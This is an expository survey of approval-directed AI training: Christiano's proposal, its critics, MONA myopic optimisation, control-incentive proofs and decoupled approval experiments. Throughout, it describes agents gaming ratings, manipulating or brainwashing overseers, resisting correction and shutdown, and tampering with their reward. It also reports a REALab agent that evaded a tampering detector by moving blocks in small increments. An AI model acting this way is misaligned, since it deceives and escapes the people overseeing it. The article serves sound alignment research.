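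Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, likens each round to two steps forward and one step back. The owner and her assistant together are far more capable than the assistant alone, and the new assistant's ability falls somewhere between the two. Its overseer is therefore always more capable than it is, and can thoroughly check a few of its actions chosen at random.

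Hubinger sees an advantage for approval over imitation because judging work is easier than producing it. A model that seeks approval might offer ideas that no human would have had, but it might also offer bad ideas that sound convincing. If testing exposes the bad ideas quickly, people will notice, but if that takes years, the method will look better than it is.

Hubinger also compares what the two methods would produce if developers could repeat them indefinitely. Imitation would produce a vast tree of humans consulting other humans. The approval tree would also have models at every level, each trained to win the approval of the humans and models below it. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee that this tree is safe, because the models may game their ratings. The approval method can reproduce the all-human tree if the human scores each answer by how close it is to what she would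 have said before seeing it, but she then gives up the hope of getting ideas she could not have had herself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing critic of optimistic views on alignment, doubted that the parts of Christiano's plan would work together. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he complained that answering one of his objections tended to make other difficulties worse, and that he could see no single concrete set-up in which the whole scheme works. Zhu's guide also lists as an open problem how to make an agent more capable in this way without introducing behaviour its operators don't want. Without a solution, the owner has to choose between an assistant that does only what she can understand and one she cannot fully check.

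### Careless overseers

Christiano thought that an approval-directed agent would "fail gracefully" when its overseer did the job badly. If an apathetic Hugh merely glances at each proposal, Arthur becomes listless rather than pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values with all his ingenuity. Hugh would soon notice the problem, unless he had deliberately approved of actions that concealed it.

Suppose a firm's accounting software wrongly records every disputed invoice as paid. An assistant that plans over many months to maximise recorded payments has a reason to provoke disputes and to stop the owner from repairing the software. If the owner instead trains the assistant by scoring its emails, and scores them too generously because she is bored, it writes polite but rather useless emails. It gains nothing by hiding this, because under myopic training no email earns credit for the scores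 of later ones.

An owner who pays attention can still rate carelessly. If the owner gives higher scores to emails that sound confident about the law, the assistant learns to sound confident whether or not it is right. That confidence also makes its mistakes harder to spot. Developers have since found a similar problem in chatbots that flatter their users.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a July 2026 follow-up by Byrnes, includes a warning about much more capable systems. Suppose people ask an AI for a plan to make superintelligence safe, and the AI ruthlessly pursues the single goal of pleasing them in the short term. At best it will try to convince them, and people sometimes find incorrect plans convincing. An AI that aimed to please them in the long term would be worse, since it would have a reason to take over the world and brainwash them. The comparison supports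 Christiano's claim that short-term approval fails less violently, but not his expectation that people would quickly notice the failure.

Christiano also considered whether the agent might end up serving the wrong overseer. A clever impostor would approve of whatever looked reasonable to Hugh, since otherwise Hugh would fix the fault and the impostor would lose all influence. Christiano thought the agent was unlikely to end up with such an impostor by accident, because a botched description of Hugh will probably not describe someone else equally intelligent. A more practical danger is that someone else gains access to the system and enters ratings. If Arthur acts on predictions of future ratings, forged ones could affect his behaviour before anyone enters them.

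### Changing course and switching off

A half-trained agent may resist the rest of its training. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that an agent usually achieves a goal better by continuing to pursue it, so a partly learned goal often gives it a reason to avoid further updates. Designers could be stuck with their first mistake, and Christiano worried that this could include subtler commitments, such as poor starting probabilities or a bad way of handling infinity. An approval-directed agent has no stake in keeping any of these. If Hugh approves of changing its reasoning, design or even overseer, it makes the change.

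The same applies to switching an agent off. Christiano imagined an agent that has strong instructions to shut down but believes it could serve its users better by continuing to run. If the users rate shutting down more highly, it shuts down. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts this kind of correction, and Christiano used the word broadly, for an agent that also keeps people informed and in control. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) stressed that the agent turns off simply because its overseer prefers it to, without special machinery or delicately balanced incentives.

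Christiano also argued that an agent with a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants can still know that she would like the idea corrected, and will help her correct it. If it designs a successor, it will try to design one that understands her better. He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm. He contrasted this agent with one that accepts correction only because doing so serves its own long-term values. Even if those values almost matched the overseer's, the slight difference would make the two adversaries.

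All this depends heavily on the overseer. Because she can change anything, she can also make a change she will regret. One bad approval, such as handing the ratings over to someone she has misjudged, could have lasting effects even after thousands of good ones. Christiano also acknowledged that approval-direction offers little insight into how a machine should doubt its own reasoning, because it leaves that problem to the human.

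An off switch is also of little use if the agent can talk people out of using it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Christiano's shutdown example covers only the first part of this definition, following instructions.

### What a rough model of people can predict

Christiano thought that an agent could avoid the worst outcomes with very little understanding of people. An agent with even the vaguest idea of human beings could guess that they would not approve of an AI killing them. He compared the right interpretation of human preferences to the centre of a massive crater. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating her, and will eventually reach the centre.

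As Christiano reports on Arbital, Yudkowsky objected that a learner might draw the wrong general rule from its examples. It could infer that humans approve of whatever maximises expected utility, using a notion of utility slightly different from theirs. If killing the users maximised that utility in some new situation, the learner would predict that they approve.

Christiano replied that this would be an objectively bad prediction, and that the question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that. In *Corrigibility* he argued that it is easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to devise a plan that does, so an agent clever enough to deceive its overseer should also be clever enough to predict her objection. Smarter agents should also predict her better, so weaker ones would provide evidence well in advance. He limited this argument mostly to situations like those in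 training, and treated the predictor's reliability elsewhere as a separate problem.

Yudkowsky was less confident that the early evidence would show what mattered. In another exchange on Arbital, he and Christiano discussed an AI that a user tells to paint all the cars pink. Christiano wanted the AI to learn which steps people would approve of along the way, and to learn from their ratings that they reject plans with huge side effects. Yudkowsky answered that a simple system might seem to have learned the concept perfectly only because its test problems matched its training problems. Such a test would not check the most important assumption, that the learning carries over to very different situations.

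Christiano has largely been right about prediction. Today's language models can readily predict that people would object to an AI killing them. But an agent can predict disapproval without acting on the prediction. Christiano warned in his 2014 essay that agents which maximise approval in test cases might not do so in general, just as humans do not reliably maximise their number of offspring although evolution selected them for reproducing. He first thought this made it hard to find approval-directed agents by searching through candidates and testing only their behaviour, but later came to think that such a search could probably produce them.

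Ryan Carey, who later co-wrote *Human Control*, raised a different problem in reply to Christiano's picture of the crater. An agent may well be safe there if its actions resemble those that people ordinarily take, but if it searches for the highest-rated action, it may find an extreme one that nobody foresaw. Suppose a model of the owner's approval is accurate on 9,999 of 10,000 possible emails but gives the top score to one dreadful email. An assistant that always picks the top-scoring email sends the dreadful one every time, while one that picks at random from the best-scoring tenth sends it once in a thousand times.

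Christiano had anticipated part of this difficulty. If Arthur maximises Hugh's approval, Arthur may find and take actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake. If Hugh also rates the steps in Arthur's thinking, Hugh can disapprove of looking for such mistakes. But Hugh may misjudge the steps too, and Arthur cannot consult him about every movement of data, because consulting him requires moving data. Christiano thought the most important question for further work was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it.

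### Winning over the rater

An agent that seeks approval has a reason to influence the person who gives it. Christiano argued that this incentive operates only when a person looks at a proposed action, not when the agent carries it out. The invoice assistant gains from a draft email whose wording sways the owner as she reads it, but not from changing her mind after the email is sent. Christiano acknowledged that some researchers considered this incentive a deal-breaker.

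Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, argued that manipulation is hard even to define. Suppose an ageing billionaire asks his valet for the family photo albums to help him decide how to divide his money among his grandnephews. If the valet puts the best pictures of one grandnephew on top, that is plainly manipulation, and an AI could learn from examples not to do it. But suppose the billionaire wants to give his money to a good charity instead, and asks the valet what makes a charity good. The valet can talk about administrative costs, health or animals, and each answer will leave the billionaire with different values. Armstrong concluded that if an AI can convince anyone of anything in an hour of gentle, enjoyable conversation, no list of forbidden techniques can be complete.

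Christiano replied that he would ask the AI what it was trying to achieve in the conversation. If it said it wanted him to believe X, he would tell it that he didn't want that kind of influence. If it lied, further questions would probably expose an inconsistency unless it told an elaborate set of lies, which would be a far more brazen failure than influencing him through a pleasant chat. Armstrong answered that a truthful reply can also mislead, since the valet could say that he was helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities.

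Wei Dai, another critic of Christiano's proposals, described a case in which an AI leads its user to adopt a mistaken value without deceiving her. The AI openly suggests discussing whether she should value X. It honestly says that she probably should, but its understanding of moral philosophy is skewed. It explains the arguments clearly and answers her questions honestly, and she is persuaded. Because the AI defers to her current values, it then defers to the mistaken one, and nothing corrects either of them. Dai worried that small errors of this kind could compound.

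Christiano agreed that this could happen but thought it a separate and less urgent problem. People who reflect without AI also reach wrong conclusions. He found it plausible that changes such as compulsory schooling and weaker family ties had already done more than AI would to shift people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. Dai wanted an AI at least as competent in moral philosophy as in persuasion. Approval-directed training doesn't guarantee that, because the overseer who rates the AI's philosophical arguments is the same person those arguments persuade.

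### Small steps and their sum

Even without manipulation, an overseer who rates single actions can miss their combined effect. Christiano assumed that Hugh is coherent when he argued that approved steps lead to approved behaviour, but the owner of the printing firm might not be. Suppose the assistant offers instalments to forty customers who owe $1,200 each, and she approves every offer on its merits. Together, the offers delay $48,000 in payments, and she cannot pay her staff in March. She would have foreseen this if the later files had mentioned the earlier offers.

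The remedy is to show Hugh, the overseer, the running total. But this conflicts with one of Christiano's answers to how Hugh can supervise an agent more capable than himself, which is to have him judge smaller and smaller pieces of its work. Smaller pieces tell him less about the whole. In an example from Zhu's guide, teams of AI assistants are all trying to help an operator who wants more revenue for YouTube. One team proposes increasing views. Another team, which doesn't understand why views matter, increases them by counting each one three times.

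Zhu answers the worry that subtle mistakes may add up to a catastrophe by saying that humans make such mistakes too. Christiano's programme aims only for assistants that do not try to cause a catastrophe. That is a reasonable goal, but the owner of the printing firm wants more from her assistant, including help keeping the firm able to pay its staff.

### Judging the plan before it succeeds

Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, explains how approval might resist manipulation. An agent that predicts its reward and tries to maximise it has an incentive to tamper with whatever supplies the reward. Researchers call this tampering wireheading. One remedy is to have the agent score its plans with its current utility function, the measure it uses to compare futures. A plan to rewrite the function so that it always gives the highest score then scores badly, because it achieves nothing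 by the current measure.

Approval-direction applies the same remedy to a human evaluator. Suppose the invoice assistant could brainwash the owner into rating everything 1. An agent that maximised her future ratings would do so, but an approval-directed agent chooses based on how she would rate each action now, before any brainwashing. If she would give brainwashing 0.01 and a polite reminder 0.7, the agent sends the reminder.

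This protects the owner from the effects of carrying out a plan, but not from a misleading description of it. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo has also argued that rating actions can give an agent the same incentives as rewarding outcomes. Demski also questioned whether people can trust a learned model of human evaluation, and how an agent that doesn't plan ahead can compete with agents that do.

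Byrnes, who rejects amplification, built on Demski's account in 2026 and argued that human pride already works this way. In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. But as soon as he considers the trick, he imagines how Hugh would react to it, and the idea repels him, even though the real Hugh would never find out. Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, a hypothetical innate mechanism that gives people a burst of pleasure when they see themselves as the kind of person their idols would approve of. Alex may still go through with the trick if other motives are stronger.

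By this analogy, if a few people sometimes act from this motive, then a brain can have it, and researchers may be able to find out how. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* extends this to argue that if humans can do things that lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too. Neither argument shows that training an agent on ratings would give it Alex's kind of pride.

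Byrnes left two difficulties open. The learned substitute may come to differ from the real overseer, and the overseer's competence is limited. An AI inventing futuristic nanotechnology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up, and a model of today's overseer would have no idea what to think of it. Human role models suggest a possible way around the second difficulty. A string theorist may be guided by what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of her conduct, although neither ever evaluated string theory. Imagining their approval can help her stay honest while she judges the physics herself.

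Dai doubted that anything keeps such imagined approval tied to what is good, because no feedback corrects the imagined judge if the two diverge. Dai also could not think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy who was motivated mainly by the approval of a historical or fictional figure, since people in those fields mainly want the approval of other living people. Byrnes replied that what a brain can do matters more than what people mainly do, and did not claim to have a plan for building such an AI. In Christiano's protocol, the real overseer provides the missing feedback by reviewing a random sample of actions, but she can correct the substitute only on what she understands. The string theorist's role models seemed to avoid this restriction.

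## Formal results on what approval rewards an agent for

Much of Christiano's case for approval consists of claims about incentives. He expected that an agent that is rewarded for one action at a time would gain nothing by hiding its mistakes or by winning the overseer's favour for later. Other researchers have since stated some of these claims precisely enough to prove them or to find where they fail. Their proofs concern the behaviour that scores best in training, and a trained agent may behave differently.

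### The two objectives

Farquhar and colleagues write the objectives as follows. At step i the agent is in situation sᵢ. Its policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses, so π(sᵢ) is the action it takes there and r(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) is the reward for that action. E stands for an expected value. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

r(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, π(sᵢ₊₁)) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, π(sᵢ₊₂)) + …]

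with the sum running to the last step. Myopic training keeps only the reward for the present action. In MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, that reward has two parts:

rᴵ(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) + rᴬ(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))

Here rᴵ is the score for what the action achieves immediately, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In practice, a single rating can cover both.

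Suppose the invoice assistant is choosing its first email to the bookshop. It can send a polite reminder, which the owner rates 0.7, or ask the bookshop to confirm payments to the assistant itself instead of through the bank, which she finds odd and rates 0.4. Next week's rating will depend on whether the account looks settled. After a reminder the assistant can expect 0.5, but under the odd arrangement it could falsely record the debt as paid and expect 1. With γ at 0.9, the reminder is worth 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.15 to an ordinary agent and the odd arrangement is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, so ordinary training favours the odd arrangement. Myopic training compares only 0.7 with 0.4, so it favours the reminder. This works even if the owner can't tell what the arrangement is for, because she rates it lower when she sees no good reason for it.

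An agent that looks only at its present rating can still be effective. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if rᴬ equals the total reward a perfect agent would go on to collect after the action, then the myopic agent is perfect too. More usefully, they prove that if rᴬ equals the total that a particular, possibly imperfect expert would go on to collect, the myopic agent does at least as well as that expert in every situation. This is because at each step it takes the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, and the expert's own choice is always among its options. It may therefore do better than the expert, whereas an imitator can at most equal the expert. Both results assume that the forecasts in rᴬ are accurate and define success by the designers' reward, which may itself be wrong.

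### What the agent gains by controlling

The main theorem of Farquhar and colleagues uses a method from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). The method uses causal influence diagrams, which represent a decision problem as points joined by arrows. One point stands for the agent's decision, others for things in the world, and at least one for utility, the quantity that training maximises. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another.

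Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that recommends posts and gets utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The algorithm has what they call an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions if it could change the expected number of clicks by choosing a post purely for its effect on opinions, with everything else staying as it was under its best policy. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to utility. Here the path runs from posts to opinions to clicks, so the algorithm may get more clicks by making the user angrier and easier to predict.

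They suggest rewarding the algorithm for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using a separate model of what the user liked at the start. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the algorithm's utility, so it has no incentive to change them. The incentive would return if the model reflected how earlier posts had changed the user.

Farquhar and colleagues apply the same test to an agent that acts many times. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, arrows run from the present action to the present state, then to the next state, and so on to every later reward. All those rewards count as utility, so the agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from now until the end. Under MONA, only the present rᴵ and rᴬ count as utility for the present action, so the agent has a control incentive only on those two and the present state.

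The "present state" in this diagram includes the action's immediate results, such as the draft on the owner's screen, so the assistant can still gain by misleading her as she reads it. The theorem therefore supports Christiano's claim that an agent has an incentive to influence the rater only when she looks at a proposed action.

The proof is short and hard to fault, but control incentives are a limited measure of danger. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, their test does not compare the strength of incentives, so a diagram looks the same whether misleading the owner benefits the assistant a great deal or hardly at all. The test also ignores side effects, so it would miss an assistant that gradually made the owner's taste in emails cruder when no reward depended on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives from intention, which concerns an agent's reasons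 for choosing its policy. An agent could intend something that its training never rewarded, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with a character of its own might pursue reward hacks in this way.

An agent may also stumble on a long reward hack because the hack's first step looks good for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues say they therefore cannot prove that myopic training rules out any definite class of hacks. Looking further ahead does not always raise the total reward. In a small decision problem they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91, while one that looks two steps ahead collects −91. Although their theorem does not prove it, they still think accidental hacks are much less dangerous in the real world than hacks that training searches for, because a long plan that looks good but is secretly bad is hard to find by chance.

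### Approval that depends on results

The theorem also requires the diagram to be right, and the owner can easily make it wrong. If she waits for the bank statement before rating an email, she adds a path from the email to the rating, through the bookshop's response and then the statement. The assistant now has an incentive to control the statement.

Less obvious arrangements have the same effect. Suppose she has an older, unchanging copy of the assistant finish the correspondence in a simulation, and rates the email by how it ends. The assistant can't coordinate with its later self this way, but it can learn to write emails that steer the copy. Farquhar and colleagues found that reward hacking returned when they tried something similar with loan applications.

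They rank ways of constructing approval by expected safety. The safest is for the owner to ask whether the email would help if she wrote all the later ones herself, which restricts the assistant to plans she could carry out. They expect it will often be better for her to judge the email's usefulness assuming the assistant will carry on, without seeing what it does next. Handing the forecast to a prediction market allows cleverer plans, but traders who spot a trick may bet that it will work, and the owner would then reward it without knowing why. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) starts from the open problem of how the guarantee weakens as approval depends more on results.

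### Ngo's equivalent reward

Ngo argued in 2020 that the choice between the two objectives matters less than it seems. Let M(s, a) be the approval an overseer gives to action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Ngo defined a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where "max" picks out the highest rating among the actions a′ available next. An ordinary agent that maximises the discounted total of R will choose the same actions as a myopic agent that maximises M.

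The formula comes from the definition of an optimal value function, Q(s, a), which is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best next action: Q(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′). Replacing Q with M and solving for R gives Ngo's formula.

Suppose the owner rates an offer of instalments at 10, and the best email available the following week will be rated 8. With γ at 0.9, the offer's immediate reward is R = 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. An ordinary agent adds the discounted future value, 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, for a total of 10. Suppose a firm demand is rated 9 but leads to a quarrel in which the best next email is rated only 2. Its immediate reward is much higher, at 9 − 0.9 × 2 = 7.2, but its total is 7.2 + 1.8 = 9. The ordinary agent therefore offers instalments, as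 the myopic one does.

Ngo concluded that myopic training does not in itself prevent dangerous long-term behaviour. If the overseer's ratings accurately forecast long-run reward, an agent does well by making the same forecasts, so both myopic and non-myopic training would favour long-term planning.

The algebra is correct, but it is little help in judging which method is safer. One participant in the discussion that followed pointed out that every pattern of behaviour, even choosing at random, is optimal for some reward function. The existence of an equivalent reward therefore cannot show that an approval-trained agent would seek power. The owner would also never think to write Ngo's R, which gives the quarrelsome demand more than twice the immediate reward of the sensible offer. Whether approval is safer depends on the ratings and rewards people would really give, which was the subject of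 most of the argument between Ngo and Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper.

Shah agreed that perfect approval could be converted into perfect reward, at least when there are few actions to choose from, but saw no reason to do so, because the agent can already learn from a rating how good each action was. After the conversion, it would have to infer this from a stream of later rewards. Ngo accepted that the conversion alone would make training worse. He thought ordinary training had the advantage only when an overseer could notice that an earlier judgement was mistaken and use later rewards to correct it.

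### Judging before the results are in

Ngo's practical complaint was that approval puts the overseer at a serious disadvantage. Suppose an agent sends an email and she can't tell whether it was good. In ordinary training she can give the email a reward of 0, wait for the reply, and reward the agent then, and the learning algorithm passes some of the credit back to the email. In myopic training she has to judge the email before seeing the reply. Ngo made the same point about speeches, which are easier to judge after hearing the audience's reaction, and about start-up companies.

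Ngo's most striking example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Its designers needed only a simple program to tell it who had won. Ngo thought they would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merit of each move before teaching it. Farquhar and colleagues concede much of this. They say a move like AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players, would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

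Shah replied that someone has to predict long-term effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years to rate an action. Shah argued that a person should do this with help from AI systems, because leaving it to the agent is risky if people can't trust it to aim at what they think is good. Ngo granted that plans lasting decades need forecasts under any method, but said most tasks give useful evidence much sooner.

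Shah also suggested that the overseer could watch a whole sequence of actions and then rate each one separately. The learning algorithm would still be myopic, but the overseer would see results before rating. Ngo called this semi-myopia and agreed that it would reduce the handicap. But it would also remove the protection against manipulation. If an assistant's first ten emails persuade the owner that everything is going well before she rates them, she will rate all ten highly, and the earlier emails will get credit for their later effect on her. Shah accepted that anyone worried about manipulation over a certain number of steps should rate the agent's actions before it has taken that many. MONA later adopted the stricter rule.

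### The novel with propaganda in it

Ngo then argued that even the stricter rule would fail for a sufficiently capable agent. He imagined an agent learning to write bestselling novels one paragraph at a time, each too short to manipulate anyone. The agent plans a good novel that also contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge the opening paragraph, the supervisor has to predict where the story is going. If she predicts well, her forecast includes the propaganda, which sways her. She then rates the opening slightly higher, and training reinforces the agent's habit of planning to manipulate her.

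The supervisor might try to predict only that propaganda will appear, without imagining it in detail. But the propaganda may be part of what would make the book sell, and she can only find out by examining it closely. If she can't predict that much detail, Ngo argued, she can't reward other plans that depend on detail either. Someone supervising the design of a rocket, for example, must see months ahead why a particular bolt is needed. Ngo thought engineering tolerates vague forecasts less well than persuasion does, so forecasts too vague to manipulate the supervisor would also be too vague to train a good engineer.

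This is a real dilemma for anyone who wants an approval-trained agent to match the best that ordinary training could produce. It depends on the supervisor judging an action by imagining what this agent will do next. In the safest arrangement Farquhar and colleagues describe, she instead asks how she would finish the book herself. Her forecast then contains no propaganda unless she would have written some, but she also gives no credit for a plot twist she would not have thought of. The rocket comparison is also more an intuition than an argument, since people often approve a design without foreseeing every bolt, and approve the bolts later.

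Ngo and Shah disagreed more generally about how people evaluate actions. Ngo thought people naturally think in terms of outcomes, so an overseer of a capable agent would end up predicting results and scoring them, and might as well score the real results instead. Shah thought people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only in new situations. He noted that most people reject killing one patient to give organs to five others, and doubted they do so by adding up results. Evidence from people who have trained agents by hand is more directly relevant to this dispute than either man's impression of ordinary life.

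### How much harm a small mistake can do

Shah defended approval mainly by arguing that small errors in it are unlikely to reward catastrophic behaviour, whereas small errors in a reward function can. He cited a well-known agent in a boat-racing game that earned points for hitting targets along the course, and learned to circle round hitting the same targets without finishing. A person rating its steering would not have approved of the circling.

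Shah accepted that a person giving rewards might also have prevented the circling, but thought that people are better at giving approval than reward. Ngo asked about an overseer who approves of whatever she expects to yield more berries. She would teach the agent to gather power, since power helps in gathering berries. Shah replied that the overseer would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world. This assumes she can recognise the attempt from single steps.

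A later theorem supports the part of Shah's claim that concerns rewards. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) studied rewards that confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want because it leads to something else. Their example has three states, which the printing firm can illustrate. An ordinary week, in which the assistant has no success, is worth 0. If the assistant tries, it has a 1% chance of moving to a week in which a customer promises to pay. That week is worth −1 because dealing with promises is tiresome. The assistant can then collect the money, worth 100, and return to ordinary weeks, or it can stay and extract another promise.

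Always collecting the money gives an average reward of about 0.97 a week, the best possible. Suppose the owner mistakenly sets the reward for a promise at 5, because promises usually lead to payment. Under the mistaken reward, collecting the money averages about 1.03 a week, because the assistant then waits a long time for the next customer, while extracting promises for ever averages 5. An agent that maximises the mistaken reward therefore never collects anything, and its true average reward is −1 a week, the worst possible.

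Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens even when the reward mixes means with ends only slightly, provided the final prize is large enough and the chance of progress small enough. They also prove that a common way of learning rewards from human choices produces the same failure in this example, because people choose partly by what they expect to follow and the method treats those expectations as enjoyment. The theorems cover one tiny problem, but the same failure seems likely wherever people can rarely reach the real goal and can easily repeat a step towards it.

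This matters for approval because good approval depends heavily on what an action is expected to lead to. If a developer collected the owner's ratings and trained an ordinary agent to maximise their sum, the assistant could keep seeking promises of payment instead of collecting the money. Myopic training avoids this problem. Once a customer has promised to pay, the agent compares only the actions open to it at that moment, and the owner will rate collecting the money above asking for another promise. Ngo's formula avoids the problem by subtracting the best rating available at the next step. Marklund and colleagues cite earlier work by Knox and colleagues on a similar correction, which scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one. This correction preserves the optimal behaviour if the scores are exact, but agents did badly when the scores were only approximate.

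None of this proves that small errors in approval are harmless. If every rating is within 0.05 of what it should be, a myopic agent will choose an action whose proper rating is at most 0.1 below the best. But if the ratings do not reflect the stakes, 0.1 may be the difference between a detour and a collapsing bridge. Demski, who joined the discussion, added that separate errors on separate questions do little damage, but a single wrong conclusion about human values that feeds into thousands of ratings could be as harmful as a bad reward.

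By the end, Ngo and Shah agreed that having to forecast results is a handicap for the overseer, and that myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking. An agent may, for example, reason years ahead to work out which email its owner will rate highest today. Shah did not count short-sighted thinking among the method's main benefits. He also granted that myopic training probably has little advantage if the agent is more capable than its overseer, and he put his hopes in methods, such as amplification, that keep the overseer more capable. Ngo granted that approval forces overseers to keep watching, and he favoured adding some approval to training that otherwise rewards results. They still disagreed about whether a capable overseer can judge actions other than by estimating their consequences.

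### Rating one action while taking another

Ngo acknowledged that his equivalence holds only if the agent cannot interfere with its own feedback, but he thought agents were unlikely to discover such interference by chance during training. Uesato, Ngo and colleagues studied what happens when agents can interfere.

They model the problem using a corruption function, which can change the human's true rating of an action before the agent receives it. Suppose the invoice assistant can send a polite reminder, which deserves 0.7, or meddle with the spreadsheet where the owner records her scores, which deserves 0.1. Meddling adds 5 to whatever score she enters next. If training always uses the score for the action just taken, the reminder receives 0.7 and meddling receives 5.1. Myopic training doesn't help, because meddling immediately raises its own score.

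Decoupled approval changes which action the human rates. In each situation, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, and the human rates the other, called the query. Training adjusts the agent using only the query and its rating.

Suppose the assistant currently chooses each action half the time. When the query is the polite reminder, the assistant has actually meddled in half the cases, so the recorded score is 0.7 or 5.7, averaging 3.2. When the query is meddling, the score is 0.1 or 5.1, averaging 2.6. The reminder scores 0.6 higher on average, which is its true advantage. Actual meddling raises both averages equally because the query and the assistant's action were drawn independently.

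Uesato and colleagues prove this for two standard learning methods. Policy gradient methods adjust the probability of each action. With decoupling, their average adjustment is the same as it would be without corruption. A bonus that does not depend on the query would push up the probability of every query equally, and these pushes cancel out because probabilities must add up to 1. Q-learning instead estimates each action's score. Its decoupled version eventually learns the true differences between ratings, as long as it corrects for asking about some actions more often than others. Neither proof requires the owner to recognise meddling, which is a considerable advantage over methods that try to detect and punish it.

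The proofs require her ratings to be accurate and the corruption to add the same amount to every query's score. Uesato and colleagues consider the second assumption too strong for many real settings. For example, if meddling replaced every score with 1, the agent would learn nothing. They also discuss self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for queries about themselves, such as an email to the owner arguing that emails like it are excellent. They suspect that decoupling would still work if the agent rarely chose such actions, but they did not prove it.

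Decoupling also does little when the wording of a query misleads the person reading it. The owner has to read the draft to rate it, and a false but confident statement about the law will raise the score of that draft and no other. So the method protects the channel that carries ratings to the agent much better than it protects the judgement behind them. It can also make judging harder, because the owner must imagine the effects of an action the agent did not take.

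### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupling in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks encodes the score the agent receives, so pushing a block changes the score. The agent was supposed to collect small apples worth 1 each and then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the received score ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

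The approval in this experiment came from a neural network rather than from people. The network had already learned the task with secure rewards, and its ratings included no deliberate penalty for tampering. The blocks delivered task rewards to the ordinary agent and ratings to the approval agents.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
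| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% roughly indicates how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. Switching to myopic approval, even without decoupling, produced most of the improvement over ordinary training, although that switch changes both the kind of feedback and how far ahead the agent looks. Without decoupling, the approval agents gathered apples as intended and did not seek out blocks, but they tampered when their route took them past one. One would expect this behavior from the control-incentive theorem.

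The penalty for detected tampering failed. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent that had not trained against it. But when Uesato and colleagues used the detector to penalize tampering during training, the new agent learned to shift each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

For most methods, the results are averages over two training runs. Each run took roughly 100 million steps, which is far more feedback than people could provide. The experiment is good evidence that the incentives in the proofs affect real learning algorithms, even where the assumption about corruption does not strictly hold. It does not show how well training on people's ratings would work.

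### Whose decision theory governs

Whether the overseer sees the result also affects how the agent reasons about predictions of its own behaviour. Philosophers study such reasoning through Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor that is right 90% of the time puts two boxes in front of you. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. You choose after the predictor has filled the boxes.

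Evidential decision theory recommends the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken. If you take only the opaque box, you can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. If you take both, you can expect 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. So evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. It recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever is there.

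Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asked what an agent will do if its only goal is a high score from an overseer. The overseer may use one decision theory to estimate how much good the action did, and the agent may use another to work out which action will score best.

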